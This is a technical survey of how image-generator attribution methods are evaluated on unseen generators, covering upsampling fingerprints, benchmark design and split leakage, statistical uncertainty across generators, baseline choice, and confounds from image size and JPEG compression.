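# Testing whether generative-model attribution works on unseen architectures, datasets and resolutions

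## What generative-model attribution is and what can be new at test time

Generative-model attribution means identifying the model that produced an image. Investigators want it to trace fabricated images to their source, and developers want it to show that somebody has copied their model. Detection, a related task, means determining only whether any model generated the image. Some attribution schemes rely on a watermark that the model's owner adds. Passive attribution instead uses traces that generation unintentionally leaves in the pixels.

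In this field's stricter usage, a generator is one particular trained model, so two networks with the same design but different weights (the numbers that training adjusts) count as two generators. A trace is a fingerprint if it is stable across one generator's images and differs between generators. *ManiFPT* (Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2024) formally defines fingerprints based on how far generated images lie from real ones.

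Attribution methods now do very well on images from generators that supplied their training data. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) reached 98.9% accuracy on a benchmark of 25 generators, where random guessing would score 4%. However, *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) describes trained source classifiers as strong in-distribution but poor at generalising beyond it.

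### Where fingerprints come from

Most image generators enlarge a small block of numbers into a picture, and the layers that do this, called upsampling layers, are the best-understood source of traces. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (Zhang, Karaman and Chang, 2019) showed that the two most common designs are both equivalent to inserting a row of zeros after each row and a column of zeros after each column, then filling the gaps by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours.

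Inserting zeros also changes the image's frequency spectrum, which describes the image as a sum of repeating patterns of different spacing. Take a one-dimensional signal of $N$ points with spectrum $X(k)$. After zero insertion it has $2N$ points, and its new spectrum satisfies $X'(k) = X(k)$ in the lower half and $X'(k+N) = X(k)$ in the upper half, so the high frequencies now hold a spurious second copy of the original spectrum. The convolution would have to filter out that copy, but a learned filter isn't guaranteed to do so. Any part of the copy that remains appears in the image as a faint checkerboard. In the spectrum of one generated face whose resolution had been doubled twice, the checkerboard showed up as bright spots at one quarter and three quarters of the width and height.

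*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) reported that smoother upsampling methods leave weaker artifacts. But *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) found that upsampling alone could not explain all the differences between generated and real spectra.

Three kinds of generator matter for attribution. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images while a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Diffusion models start from noise and gradually remove it. Some work directly on pixels, while latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion work on a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent code, which a decoder then expands into pixels. The decoder is half of an autoencoder (usually a variational autoencoder, or VAE), a pair of networks that compress and restore images. Autoregressive generators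 predict an image as a sequence of tokens, each of which points to an entry in a fixed codebook. In the design that *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) describes, a transformer predicts the tokens and a convolutional decoder turns them into pixels. Attribution research came to autoregressive generators late; *PRADA* (2025) presents what its authors believe is the first attribution method designed for them.

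So many otherwise different pipelines have an enlarging step near the end. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) compared three latent diffusion models and found that the enlargement factor fixed the position of the spectral peaks, which fell at multiples of 1/4 where the decoder enlarged fourfold and at multiples of 1/8 where it enlarged eightfold. The strength of the peaks varies a good deal, though. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) found clear peaks for Stable Diffusion and GLIDE but much weaker ones for ADM and DALL·E 2, although all four are diffusion models.

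A decoder's trace can also be far more specific than its enlargement factor. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, passed images through an autoencoder and measured how much their internal representation in a vision network changed. An image changes very little when it passes through the decoder that produced it. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs, the test identified 94–100% of the images from four Stable Diffusion versions when it used the exact decoder, but only 7–42% when it used a near-identical one. The gap was widest for SDXL, where two releases of one autoencoder, with slightly different weights, gave detection rates of 7% and 100% on the same images. Pandey found the matching decoder for SDXL only after the version first chosen had failed, so that case is an explanation after the fact.

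### From camera noise to learned fingerprints

The idea of a fingerprint came from camera forensics. Manufacturing flaws make each sensor respond to light slightly unevenly, and the resulting noise pattern recurs in every photograph from that camera. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, borrowed the camera method and applied it to GANs. They ran a denoising filter $f$ on each image $X_i$ and subtracted the result, which removes most of the scene and leaves a residual:

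$$R_i = X_i - f(X_i), \qquad R_i = F + W_i.$$

Here $F$ is the fingerprint, which is the same in every image from that source, and $W_i$ is noise that changes from image to image. Averaging many residuals cancels the noise and leaves an estimate of $F$. With 512 residuals, the averages formed stable, nearly periodic patterns.

To attribute a new image, they compared its residual with every stored fingerprint and chose the nearest. Across 20 sets of GAN images and two real cameras, this gave 90.3% accuracy, whereas guessing at random among the 22 classes would give about 4.5%. Residuals also correlated, though more weakly, with the fingerprints of other sets from the same architecture. The two sets confused most often, male faces and smiling faces, came from one network with shared weights. If the aim is to name the generator, those two sets should have had the same label.

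In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) replaced the averaged residual with a trained neural network. They trained four GAN architectures on the same real images and fixed the output size at 128 × 128 pixels, so that differences in training data or image size could not identify the GAN. The classifier had five labels, one per GAN and one for real photographs. It scored 99.43% on faces and 98.58% on bedrooms, where the averaged-residual method scored 86.61% and 67.84%.

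Yu and colleagues then trained ten copies of one architecture, ProGAN, on the same data but from different random seeds. The copies could still be told apart, with 99.14% accuracy on faces and 97.04% on bedrooms. Changing a single training image also gave a distinct fingerprint. As a check, they trained two copies with the same seed, which came out identical, and attribution between them fell to chance. Any small change makes training take a different path and end at different weights, which act as fixed filters on every image the network produces.

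This sensitivity helps identify one exact model but makes it harder to recognise related models. It also makes the first experiment ambiguous, because the four networks differ in weights as well as architecture, and a classifier that separates them could be using either difference. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) pointed out this ambiguity in *Deepfake Network Architecture Attribution* and asked whether different models of one architecture share a fingerprint, which high accuracy with one trained network per architecture cannot establish.

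Newer generators also leave separable traces, and direct evidence shows that these traces are distinct from what the picture depicts. Livne and colleagues took only the fine detail of a generated image (frequencies above 0.25 cycles per pixel) and added it to a real photograph, a flat grey field or another generator's image. As they strengthened the added detail, their classifier increasingly attributed the result to the generator that supplied it. The effect weakened but persisted after they cut the detail into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and shuffled them.

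### What counts as the right answer

Generative-model attribution can identify the source of an image at several levels of detail. At the most exact level, it identifies a particular set of weights. Architecture-level attribution identifies the network design, regardless of the weights, seed or training data. Yang and colleagues define the architecture as the image-producing network alone, excluding the loss function and discriminator, which affect images only through the weights. They treat versions of a network for different image sizes as different architectures because the number of layers differs.

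A family is a group of generators with a common ancestor or component. In *DNA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) place two models in the same family if they use the same variational autoencoder (VAE) or highly compatible ones. According to the paper, the VAE's traces reveal the family, but the exact variant can be identified only from the part of the model that generates the latent code.

Suppose Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced an image. Version 1.3 has the same architecture and decoder but different weights. SDXL is also a latent diffusion model, but it has a different architecture and its own decoder. BigGAN is a GAN and has no autoencoder.

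| Prediction | Exact weights | Architecture | Family (shared VAE) | Kind of generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | right | right | right | right |
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | wrong | right | right | right |
| SDXL | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| BigGAN | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The levels do not always nest this neatly. HiDream, a text-to-image model, reuses Flux's autoencoder, and when Livne and colleagues clustered generators by their fingerprints, the clustering grouped it with the Flux models. Stable Diffusion 2 shares an encoder, and hence a latent space, with the 1.x versions, but has a retrained decoder. A definition based on compatible VAEs would probably put them all in one family, yet Pandey could tell the two decoders' images apart almost every time.

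A coarser label also makes the task easier. Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 24 candidate generators in six families. If the classes at each level were equally common, random guessing would identify the generator about 4% of the time and the family about 17% of the time. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level of the label and the number of classes.

### What can be new

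A test can depart from the training conditions in several ways, and the right answer changes with them.

| New at test time | Example | Best available answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a known architecture | ProGAN retrained from another seed, or a fine-tune (an existing model trained further on new data) | The architecture or family |
| The architecture | An autoregressive generator, when training covered only GANs | "Unknown", or a group of similar images |
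| The generator's training data | ProGAN trained on bedrooms instead of faces | The architecture |
| The subject matter | The same text-to-image model with new prompts | The exact generator |
| Image size or processing | The same model's images after shrinking and JPEG compression | The exact generator |

In practice, these changes happen together. A new architecture or new training data always means new weights. For a GAN trained only on faces, changing the training data also changes the subject matter of the images. With a text-to-image model, a user can change the subject matter through the prompt while the training data and weights stay the same.

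Training data can also leave marks in a model's output. Corvi and colleagues found that two diffusion models trained on heavily compressed bedroom photographs had learned to reproduce the 8 × 8 grid of JPEG compression, while the same two designs trained on another collection had not. A classifier that relied on this grid would be recognising a property of the training photographs, and could lose that clue if someone retrained the same design on less compressed ones.

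In the first three rows of the table, but not the last two, a closed-set classifier has no correct name to output. A closed-set test assumes that every image comes from a generator in the training set, so the classifier computes one score for each known generator and outputs the name with the highest score. In the network of Yu and colleagues, for instance, the fingerprint of each known GAN is a list of 512 weights in the final layer. An unseen generator has no such list, so the classifier must assign its images to a known generator. Its accuracy at naming that exact unseen generator is therefore zero, however good the underlying features are.

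Generalisation to unseen generators must therefore mean something other than naming them. The classifier can give a coarser label that still applies, such as a known architecture. It can also reject the image as unknown, as required in open-set tests, which include images from unseen generators. A common score for these tests, the open-set classification rate (OSCR), combines correct naming and correct rejection. The classifier can also sort images from unknown sources into groups without naming the sources. Finally, it can match images to a few labelled examples of a new generator, in which case the user knows the generator even though the original network was not trained on it.

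These aims can conflict. Livne and colleagues found that rejection was weakest for fine-tunes of known models, which their classifier confidently assigned to a known model in the same family. This is an error if the task is to label unseen models "unknown", but correct if the task is only to identify the family. Wang and colleagues' system makes a similar compromise. It rejects an image unless exactly one known family matches, then picks the closest variant from a fixed list. It can therefore accept an image from an unlisted variant of a known family and attribute it to a listed variant.

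### Why detection results do not carry over

A large literature tests whether detectors work on unseen generators, but its results can't safely be read as evidence about attribution, if only because the labels differ. An image from an unseen generator still has a correct label in detection, namely "generated", but it has no correct label in closed-set attribution.

Livne and colleagues argue that detection and attribution also need different evidence. A detector needs traces that many generators share and real photographs lack, whereas attribution needs traces that separate one generator from another. For example, if ten generators all upsample their latent codes eightfold, and the leftover spectral copies form peaks at multiples of 1/8, those peaks may help a detector detect images from all ten, but their positions cannot tell the ten apart. Livne and colleagues scored 98.9% on a benchmark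 of 25 generators, about ten of which share a single autoencoder. A method that recognised only the autoencoder could not have separated them.

Success at attribution does not guarantee detection of new generators, either. A fingerprint specific to one set of weights is ideal for identifying that model but may be absent from the next one. A detector works on a new generator only to the extent that the generator leaves traces the detector has learned. In the 2022 tests by Corvi and colleagues, the best detector trained on ProGAN images had an accuracy of 99.9% on ProGAN and 98.1% on StyleGAN2, another GAN, but 51.2% on the diffusion model ADM, which is about chance. Its accuracy on DALL·E 2 was only 51.9%, but it ranked generated images above real ones 94.9% of the time, so the trace had carried over even though the decision threshold had not. Adjusting the threshold can fix that kind of failure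 in a detector, but it cannot enable a closed-set attribution method to name a generator outside its set.

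## Choosing the generators, the splits and the baselines

Before training a classifier, researchers decide which generators to include, how to prompt them, how to divide the images into training and test sets, and which other methods to compare it with. These decisions largely determine whether the result is informative about new generators. They differ considerably across four recent benchmarks.

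*DRAGON* (Bertazzini, Shullani and colleagues, 2025) is the 25-generator benchmark on which Livne and colleagues tested their classifier. Its images come from diffusion models whose weights anyone can download. *OpenFake* (Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection built for testing detectors, but it also works for attribution because every generated image is labelled with its source. Livne and colleagues used 27 of its generators.

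*ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 generators and ten subject classes, such as cats, bedrooms and human faces. Each generator made two images for each of 1,000 captions per class, for a total of 20,000 images per generator. The dataset includes these 620,000 generated images and 20,000 real photographs, about 640,000 images in all. *WILD* (Bongini, Mandelli and colleagues, 2025) contains only head-and-shoulders portraits, 1,000 from each of ten known and ten unknown generators.

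| | DRAGON | OpenFake | ImageAttributionBench | WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 25 open diffusion models | 27 open and commercial | 31 open and commercial | 10 known, 10 unknown |
| Subjects | 1,000 object classes | Mostly people and news-like scenes | 10 classes | Portraits |
| Same prompts for every generator | Yes | No | Yes | Only for the known ten |
| Fixed set of unseen generators for attribution | No | No | No | Yes |

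### Which generators, and how many

DRAGON has no GANs, autoregressive models or commercial services, so it can't be used on its own to test how well a method works on a different kind of generator. But it is a hard test of distinguishing related models, because it contains SDXL and six of its derivatives, some fine-tuned and others distilled to produce similar images in fewer steps. OpenFake adds commercial generators such as Midjourney and Imagen, along with ten community variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux. ImageAttributionBench covers the most kinds of current generator, including three autoregressive models. Only WILD includes GANs, and only among its unknown generators.

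More generators make attribution harder, but the choice of generators may matter more than the number. DE-FAKE is an attribution method that classifies features from CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. When Bongini and colleagues trained DE-FAKE on 500 portraits from each of ten known generators, it scored 94.0%. When Bertazzini and colleagues trained it on 1,000 images from each of 25 generators, it averaged 62%.

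That average covers a range from 88% for the easiest generator to 16% for SDXL, which DE-FAKE often mistook for one of its own derivatives. The two benchmarks also differ in subject matter, so the drop isn't all due to related generators. Still, DE-FAKE's average would probably have been higher, without any change to the method, if Bertazzini and colleagues had left out the SDXL derivatives.

### Prompts and settings

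If one generator supplies mostly landscapes and another mostly portraits, a classifier can succeed by recognising the subject. Giving every generator the same prompts removes most of this confound. For DRAGON, Bertazzini and colleagues took the 1,000 class labels of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and had a language model expand them into detailed photographic descriptions. For WILD, a script filled in five sentence templates with details such as a person's age, clothing and facial features, and every known generator received each prompt once.

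Different generators don't produce equivalent pictures from identical prompts. Bongini and colleagues noticed that some left out a necklace mentioned in the prompt, replaced a fedora with another hat, or gave the rest of the clothing the hat's colour. A classifier could learn to tell the generators apart by these errors, but there is little reason to expect that to help with pictures of churches.

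WILD's unknown generators are a weaker control because Bongini and colleagues placed no constraints on the prompts. Three of the ten are versions of StyleGAN, which doesn't work from text. The unknown images may therefore differ from the known ones in composition and quality as well as in fingerprint, and a classifier could reject them for any of these differences. Running the known generators' prompts through the unknown text-to-image models would be a cleaner test.

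Generation settings raise a similar problem. DRAGON uses each model's default settings, which is realistic for casual users but limits each generator to one configuration. Livne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the fingerprint comes from the weights and how much from choices such as the number of denoising steps. This could matter a lot, because the open models listed in ImageAttributionBench ran for between 4 and 50 steps, and a classifier might partly be recognising the step count. A second test set generated from the same weights with different settings would separate the two explanations, but none of the four benchmarks provides one as a controlled comparison.

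Livernoche and colleagues say they generated most of the images in OpenFake themselves. They had a vision-language model caption real photographs that showed faces or newsworthy events, then gave samples of these captions to the generators. Only some of the images, mainly from certain commercial generators, came from outside collections. Livne and colleagues, however, describe OpenFake as a set of images collected in the wild, with mixed prompts and settings. The prompts do vary, but a high score on OpenFake is weaker evidence that an attribution method works on images found online than this description suggests.

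### Splitting the images

A split leaks when training gives the classifier information about the test images that it wouldn't have in real use. This can easily happen by accident when images made from the same prompt end up in both the training and test sets. In the standard test on ImageAttributionBench, Mou and colleagues split the images 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. They balance the classes but don't describe keeping images from the same caption in the same set.

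Each of the 31 generators made two images per caption, for a total of 62. If the images were split at random, then for any test image, the same generator's other image for that caption would land in the training set about 80% of the time. At least one of the caption's 62 images would almost certainly be there.

The shared caption alone can't identify the generator, because every generator received it. The twin image is a bigger concern. Both images show the same generator's version of, say, a particular stone church, so a classifier that had memorised the first might recognise the second by its content, without using any fingerprint. Mou and colleagues report no score for a split by caption, so the effect on their standard results is unknown. Assigning all of a caption's images to the same set, retraining and comparing the scores would measure it. Their second test, which trains on one subject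 class and tests on the other nine, avoids shared captions but also changes the subject matter, so it can't isolate the effect of leakage.

DRAGON has a milder version of the problem. Its "Regular" subset, which Bertazzini et al. and Livne et al. used, covers 100 object classes, with ten training images and four test images per class from each generator. Every test image therefore has ten training images of the same kind of object from the same generator, possibly made with the same prompt. The full test set covers all 1,000 classes, so a model trained on the Regular subset can be tested on the 900 classes absent from its training images.

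Bongini and colleagues split WILD by prompt, with 500 prompts for training, 200 for validation and 300 for testing. They kept all ten known generators' images for a prompt in the same set, so none of their test images shares a prompt with a training image. The test portraits still resemble the training portraits because the same templates produced both. OpenFake stores the prompt with each image, so its users can group images in the same way.

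### Holding out generators

To test a method on a new generator, researchers have to keep all of that generator's images out of training. ImageAttributionBench, despite its subtitle "How Far Are We from Generalizable Attribution?", holds out subjects but no generators, so its published scores don't measure performance on unseen generators. Researchers could use its images for such a test, for example by training on 21 generators and holding out ten.

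A held-out generator can still share components with a generator in the training set. For example, Juggernaut, which appears in both DRAGON and OpenFake, is a fine-tune of SDXL. If a researcher removes Juggernaut from training but keeps SDXL, Juggernaut counts as unseen because none of its images were used for training. But fine-tuning often leaves the decoder unchanged. If so, the classifier has already trained on many images from that decoder, and the researcher is testing it on a new variation of a known generator.

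Holding out the whole family is a different test, in which the researcher removes SDXL, all its fine-tunes and anything else that uses its decoder from the training data, so that the decoder's traces are new to the classifier. The correct answer for a Juggernaut image also changes, because "SDXL family" is no longer an available label. An average over both kinds of held-out generator mostly reflects how many relatives were left in the training data, so the researcher should report the two scores separately.

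Generators have to be grouped into families by shared components rather than by brand name. HiDream uses Flux's autoencoder, so a test that excludes every model called Flux from training but includes HiDream still trains on the Flux family. The ancestry of commercial services may be hard to establish. WILD counts Freepik's generator as one of its ten known sources, and the documentation that Bongini and colleagues cite for it describes a model called Mystic. Livernoche and colleagues list a model also called Mystic as a fine-tune of Flux. If the two are the same, three of WILD's ten known generators belong to the Flux family.

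### How certain a result about new generators can be

Suppose a researcher tests a method on ten unseen generators, with 400 images from each. The method correctly labels 85% of the images "unknown" on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between generators. How precise is the 85%?

The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if someone repeated the test with a fresh sample. Here, there are two possible samples. If the ten generators stay fixed and only the images are new, the sample size is 4,000. If the generators are new, it is ten:

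$$\text{SE}_{\text{images}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{4000}} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generators}} = \frac{15}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 4.7 \text{ points}.$$

A claim about new generators needs the standard error across generators, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 96%. The standard error across images would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 84% to 86%. Generating ten times as many images would shrink the standard error across images to about 0.2 points but leave the one across generators almost unchanged. Only adding more generators can reduce the latter much.

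A spread of 15 points may be too low. When Livne and colleagues held out OpenFake generators in repeated random draws, their classifier correctly rejected 99% of the images from Imagen 4 but only 3% of those from DALL·E 3. Across the 25 generators held out at least once, the standard deviation of the rejection rate was about 29 points, so an average over ten such generators would have a standard error of about 9 points. Repeating the draw makes the result depend less on which ten are held out, but it still tests only generators in the benchmark.

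Similarities between generators make the estimate even less certain. If the ten generators were five pairs of near-copies, and both members of a pair always gave about the same result, the effective sample size would be five and the standard error 6.7 points. Benchmark generators also aren't a random sample of future ones, because researchers pick models that are popular, affordable and available at the time. No formula corrects for a new design unlike any of them.

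### Choosing the methods to compare

A high score is more impressive if good baselines fail on the same test. Raw-Patch Attribution (RPA), which Livne and colleagues published in August 2026, is an example of how much the choice of baselines matters.

RPA cuts an image into patches of 64 × 64 pixels, letting them overlap at the edges if the image doesn't divide evenly. A small convolutional neural network (CNN), with 5.9 million adjustable weights, looks at each patch separately. It has three convolutional layers, each of which halves the width and height, followed by an averaging step and a final layer that computes one score per known generator. In training, every patch simply carries the label of its image. At test time, RPA averages the patch scores and picks the generator with the highest result:

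$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{i=1}^{P} w_i\, f_k(p_i).$$

Here $f_k(p_i)$ is the score of generator $k$ on patch $p_i$, $P$ is the number of patches, and the weights $w_i$ compensate for overlap so that every pixel counts equally. A 1024 × 1024-pixel image yields 256 patches. On DRAGON, one patch gives 91.9% accuracy, 16 patches give 98.2%, and all patches give 98.9%. In both benchmarks, about 85% of the remaining errors are confusions between generators in the same family or between neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion.

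Livne and colleagues compared RPA with four other methods that also see no model internals:

| Method | How it works | DRAGON | OpenFake |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPA | Small CNN on raw pixel patches | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| DE-FAKE | Classifier on CLIP features of the image and its prompt | 62.0% | 57.3% |
| USIA | Classifier on CLIP image features | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| LIDA | Search for similar images among the training images | 24.0% | 17.7% |
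| OCC-CLIP | A separate CLIP-based detector for each generator | 8.6% | 15.8% |

The gap is very large, but all four baselines use frozen features, which come from a network that they don't train further. None is an ordinary CNN trained on the same pixels, which is the most obvious comparison, and there was already good reason to expect one to do well. In 2025, Bongini and colleagues had trained three standard CNNs on patches of 96 × 96 pixels and averaged the scores of 50 random patches per image. These CNNs scored 99.9% to 100% on WILD's known generators, compared with 94.0% for DE-FAKE and 95.3% and 96.7% for two classifiers on CLIP features. The table is therefore strong evidence that a patch-based CNN beats frozen features on these benchmarks, but it doesn't test whether RPA beats other patch-based CNNs.

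Livne and colleagues' ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, also show how much accuracy depends on the classifier's input. With only 75 training images per generator, a classifier on raw pixels scored 91.3% and one on CLIP features 55.6%. On the 20 DRAGON generators that output 1024 × 1024 images, training on whole images gave 51.7%, while training on 64-pixel patches and averaging the results gave 98.6%. One likely reason is that 75 whole images provide only 75 training examples, whereas the same images contain 19,200 patches. Testing a CNN only on whole images would have made CNNs look poor at this task.

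The amount of training data explains little of RPA's lead over DE-FAKE. Cutting RPA's training set from 750 images per generator to 75 lowered its score by only 2.5 points. With eight images per generator, it still scored about 64%, slightly more than DE-FAKE did with roughly a hundred times as many.

For other methods, the amount of training data may matter far more. In *Are handcrafted filters helpful for attributing AI-generated images?*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2024) retrained several older methods on 250 images from each of eight generators. Mou and colleagues later trained three of those methods and a version of Li and colleagues' own method on ImageAttributionBench, where an 8:1:1 split provides about 16,000 training images per generator.

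| Method | Li and colleagues: 8 generators, 250 training images each | Mou and colleagues: 31 generators, about 16,000 training images each |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-Det (from Yang and colleagues) | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| RepMix (trains on mixed image features) | 48.6% | 90.0% |
| DCT-CNN (works on frequencies) | 48.5% | 75.2% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 99.1% | 96.6% |

The older methods did much better on the task with four times as many generators, where the lead over the best of them shrank from at least 50 points to less than four. Li and colleagues suggest that the older methods did poorly because they need large amounts of data. Their comparison therefore supports a claim about attribution from few examples, but doesn't show that the older methods are generally weak. The image collections also differ, so the table can't show exactly how much of the change is due to the amount of data.

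It is also unclear whether the lead of Li and colleagues' method came from its new component, a set of handcrafted filters that pick out fine detail. When Li and colleagues replaced these with randomly initialized filters, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 93.3%. A version of their method that used only CLIP features for its fingerprints reached 77.2%, compared with 68.0% for the best older method, Yu and colleagues' network. Much of the advantage probably came from building on CLIP, which had already learned from a vast number of images.

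Researchers often have to rebuild or adapt rival methods, which adds another source of error. Mou and colleagues left out RepMix's usual data augmentation and replaced the final step of Li and colleagues' method with a neural classifier. They also rebuilt PatchCraft, a detector, from its published description and gave it a multi-class output. It scored 73.5%, compared with 89.7% for a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image network. PatchCraft may be unsuited to attribution, as Mou and colleagues think, but a faulty reconstruction could also explain the low score. They state in the main text that they trained all methods for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the standard task, but in the appendix they list 20 for ResNet-50 and two others.

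Copying a rival method's published score avoids this problem, but the two methods may then have been tested on different images. On a separate eight-generator benchmark, where the task is to choose between two candidate generators, Livne and colleagues report 99.5% for RPA and 95.1% for AEDR, a method that passes the image through each candidate's autoencoder. They took the AEDR score from its paper but tested RPA on new images, which they generated using that paper's prompts and procedure. AEDR also needs no training, whereas RPA was trained on 350 images per generator.

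A fairer comparison would train every method on the same images, at several training-set sizes, and always include a plain patch-based CNN. Researchers who reimplement a method should first show that their version reproduces its published score on the original data. Without that check, a low score could come from a weakness in the method or an error in the reimplementation.

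## Checking whether image size or file format gives the generator away

Even a fair comparison of methods can mislead if image size or file format reveals the generator. Most generators output images of one fixed size, and a benchmark may store some images as JPEG files, which lose detail, and others in a lossless format such as PNG. A classifier can then score well by recognising the size or compression instead of the generator's fingerprint. The benchmark's own test won't expose this because its test images have the same sizes and formats as its training images, but the classifier fails when somebody later shrinks an image or saves it in another format.

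### What resizing and cropping leave behind

Many classifiers accept only one input size, so researchers resize every image first. This hides the original width and height but not the scale factor. To turn a row of $N$ pixels into a row of $M$, the software places new pixel $n$ at position $nN/M$ on the old grid (apart from a constant shift) and takes a weighted average of the old pixels nearby. The weights depend on the fractional part of that position. If $N/M$ reduces to the fraction $p/q$, the fractional parts and therefore the weights repeat every $q$ pixels, which leaves a regular pattern called a resampling trace. Shrinking 384 pixels to 256, for example, gives $N/M = 3/2$, so even and odd pixels get different weights.

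Enlarging an image leaves an even clearer trace. Enlarging a 128-pixel image to 224 pixels adds no finer detail, so its spectrum is nearly empty above about 0.29 cycles per pixel. A 1024-pixel image shrunk to 224 pixels has detail across the whole range, so a classifier could easily tell the two apart without learning anything about the generators.

Resizing an image from $N$ to $M$ pixels wide also moves its fingerprint, shifting a spectral peak at frequency $f$ to $fN/M$. For example, if a latent diffusion model's decoder leaves peaks at multiples of 1/8, halving the image moves the first peak to 1/4. Shrinking it fourfold moves that peak to 1/2, the highest frequency that pixels can represent, and pushes the others past the limit. Good resizing software filters out frequencies above the limit. Otherwise they fold back into the image as false patterns, known as aliasing. *StudioGAN* (2022),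 a benchmark of GANs, warns that some standard resizing routines cause aliasing. Two generators with identical decoders can therefore look different after resizing because their native sizes differ, and using different resizing software for each would add another confound.

Cropping avoids resampling but leaves objects at different scales. A 256-pixel square covers all of a 256 × 256 portrait but only a sixteenth of a 1024 × 1024 one, so the first crop shows a whole face and the second may show only an eye. Small patches, such as the 64-pixel ones in RPA, show less of any object, but a strand of hair still spans more pixels in the larger image.

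Some methods use both a resized view of the whole image and a crop at native resolution. *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025) does this because resizing degrades fine detail and large images exceed the network's input limits. Using both preserves more of the evidence, but a network that sees the same scene at two scales could in principle infer the original size.

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off the frequencies within each, which leaves a faint grid. Saving the result as a PNG file preserves the grid, so the file extension doesn't reliably show whether an image was ever compressed as a JPEG.

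### How well size alone can do

The best rule that sees only an image's size $s$ always picks the generator $g$ that most often produces that size. Its accuracy is

$$\sum_s \max_g P(g, s).$$

If $G$ generators are equally common and each outputs only one size, every distinct size adds $1/G$ to the rule's score. With $S$ distinct sizes, the rule therefore scores $S/G$.

GenImage, a large detection dataset that some researchers also use for attribution, pairs photographs with images from eight generators. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists four native image sizes for the eight generators. The image sizes that Mou and colleagues give for ImageAttributionBench fall into seven groups.

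| Native size | GenImage | ImageAttributionBench |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | BigGAN | |
| 256 × 256 | GLIDE, ADM, VQDM | |
| 384 × 384 | | Janus-Pro |
| 512 × 512 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Wukong | Stable Diffusion 1.5, Flux.1-schnell |
| 768 × 768 | | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Kandinsky 3 |
| 1024 × 768 | | Grok 3 |
| 1024 × 1024 | Midjourney | 23 generators |
| 1920 × 1920 | | Seedream 5.0 Lite |
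| Varies, longer side 1024 | | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| **Size-only accuracy** | 4/8 = 50% | 7/31 ≈ 23% |
| **Chance accuracy** | 1/8 = 12.5% | 1/31 ≈ 3% |

The 23% is an upper limit, because some Gemini images may have the same size as another generator's images. If all of them did, the figure would be 6/31, or about 19%.

These averages hide large differences between generators. On GenImage, the size-only rule identifies every BigGAN and Midjourney image but averages only 33% on the other six generators. Middling scores therefore deserve the most suspicion. A method that scored 60% on GenImage would be nearly five times as accurate as random guessing but only 10 points better than the size-only rule.

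Size can't explain a near-perfect score. Suppose $m$ of the $G$ generators share one size, and a classifier has overall accuracy $A$. Even if it names all the other generators perfectly, its accuracy on those $m$ must be at least

$$\frac{GA - (G - m)}{m}.$$

FSD, a few-shot detector that Mou and colleagues adapted for attribution, scored highest on ImageAttributionBench's standard test, at 97.5%. Its accuracy must therefore have been at least about 96.6% on the 23 generators that output 1024 × 1024 images, which can't be told apart by size. But a classifier may still rely partly on size and do worse on images of other sizes.

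### Evidence that classifiers use these cues

The clearest evidence comes from detection, the task of separating generated images from photographs. In all six detection datasets that Grommelt and colleagues examined, the generated images were PNG files, while most or all of the photographs were originally JPEGs. They then trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage, each on photographs and one generator's images.

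When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated test images, the detectors mistook many of them for photographs. Compression might have destroyed the generators' traces, so they also tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such traces. The detector trained on Midjourney correctly classified 80.5% of these as real, rising to 94.8% when they were compressed at JPEG quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Since compression made the detector more likely to classify photographs as real, it must have learned to treat JPEG artifacts as a sign of a real image.

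Image size mattered too. Each detector was nearly perfect on its own generator and poor on most others, but did better on generators with a similar native size. That alone is weak evidence, because generators of the same size may also be related. Wukong, for example, belongs to the Stable Diffusion family and has the same native size as the two Stable Diffusion versions. A separate test on photographs gives stronger evidence. After Grommelt and colleagues removed the difference in compression, several detectors still made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images they had trained on. The BigGAN detector, for instance, was accurate on most photographs except very small ones. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, because most of the photographs were close to 512 pixels in size.

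Finally, they removed both biases from the training data for the three 512-pixel generators. They kept only photographs with JPEG quality 96 and sides of 450 to 550 pixels, compressed the generated images to the same quality, and balanced the subject classes. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer-based network, even though the training set was about three quarters smaller. Fixing compression alone had improved transfer only slightly, so most of the gain probably came from matching sizes or balancing subjects. Accuracy for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong fell by about 7 points, which suggests that the shared size had inflated the original result.

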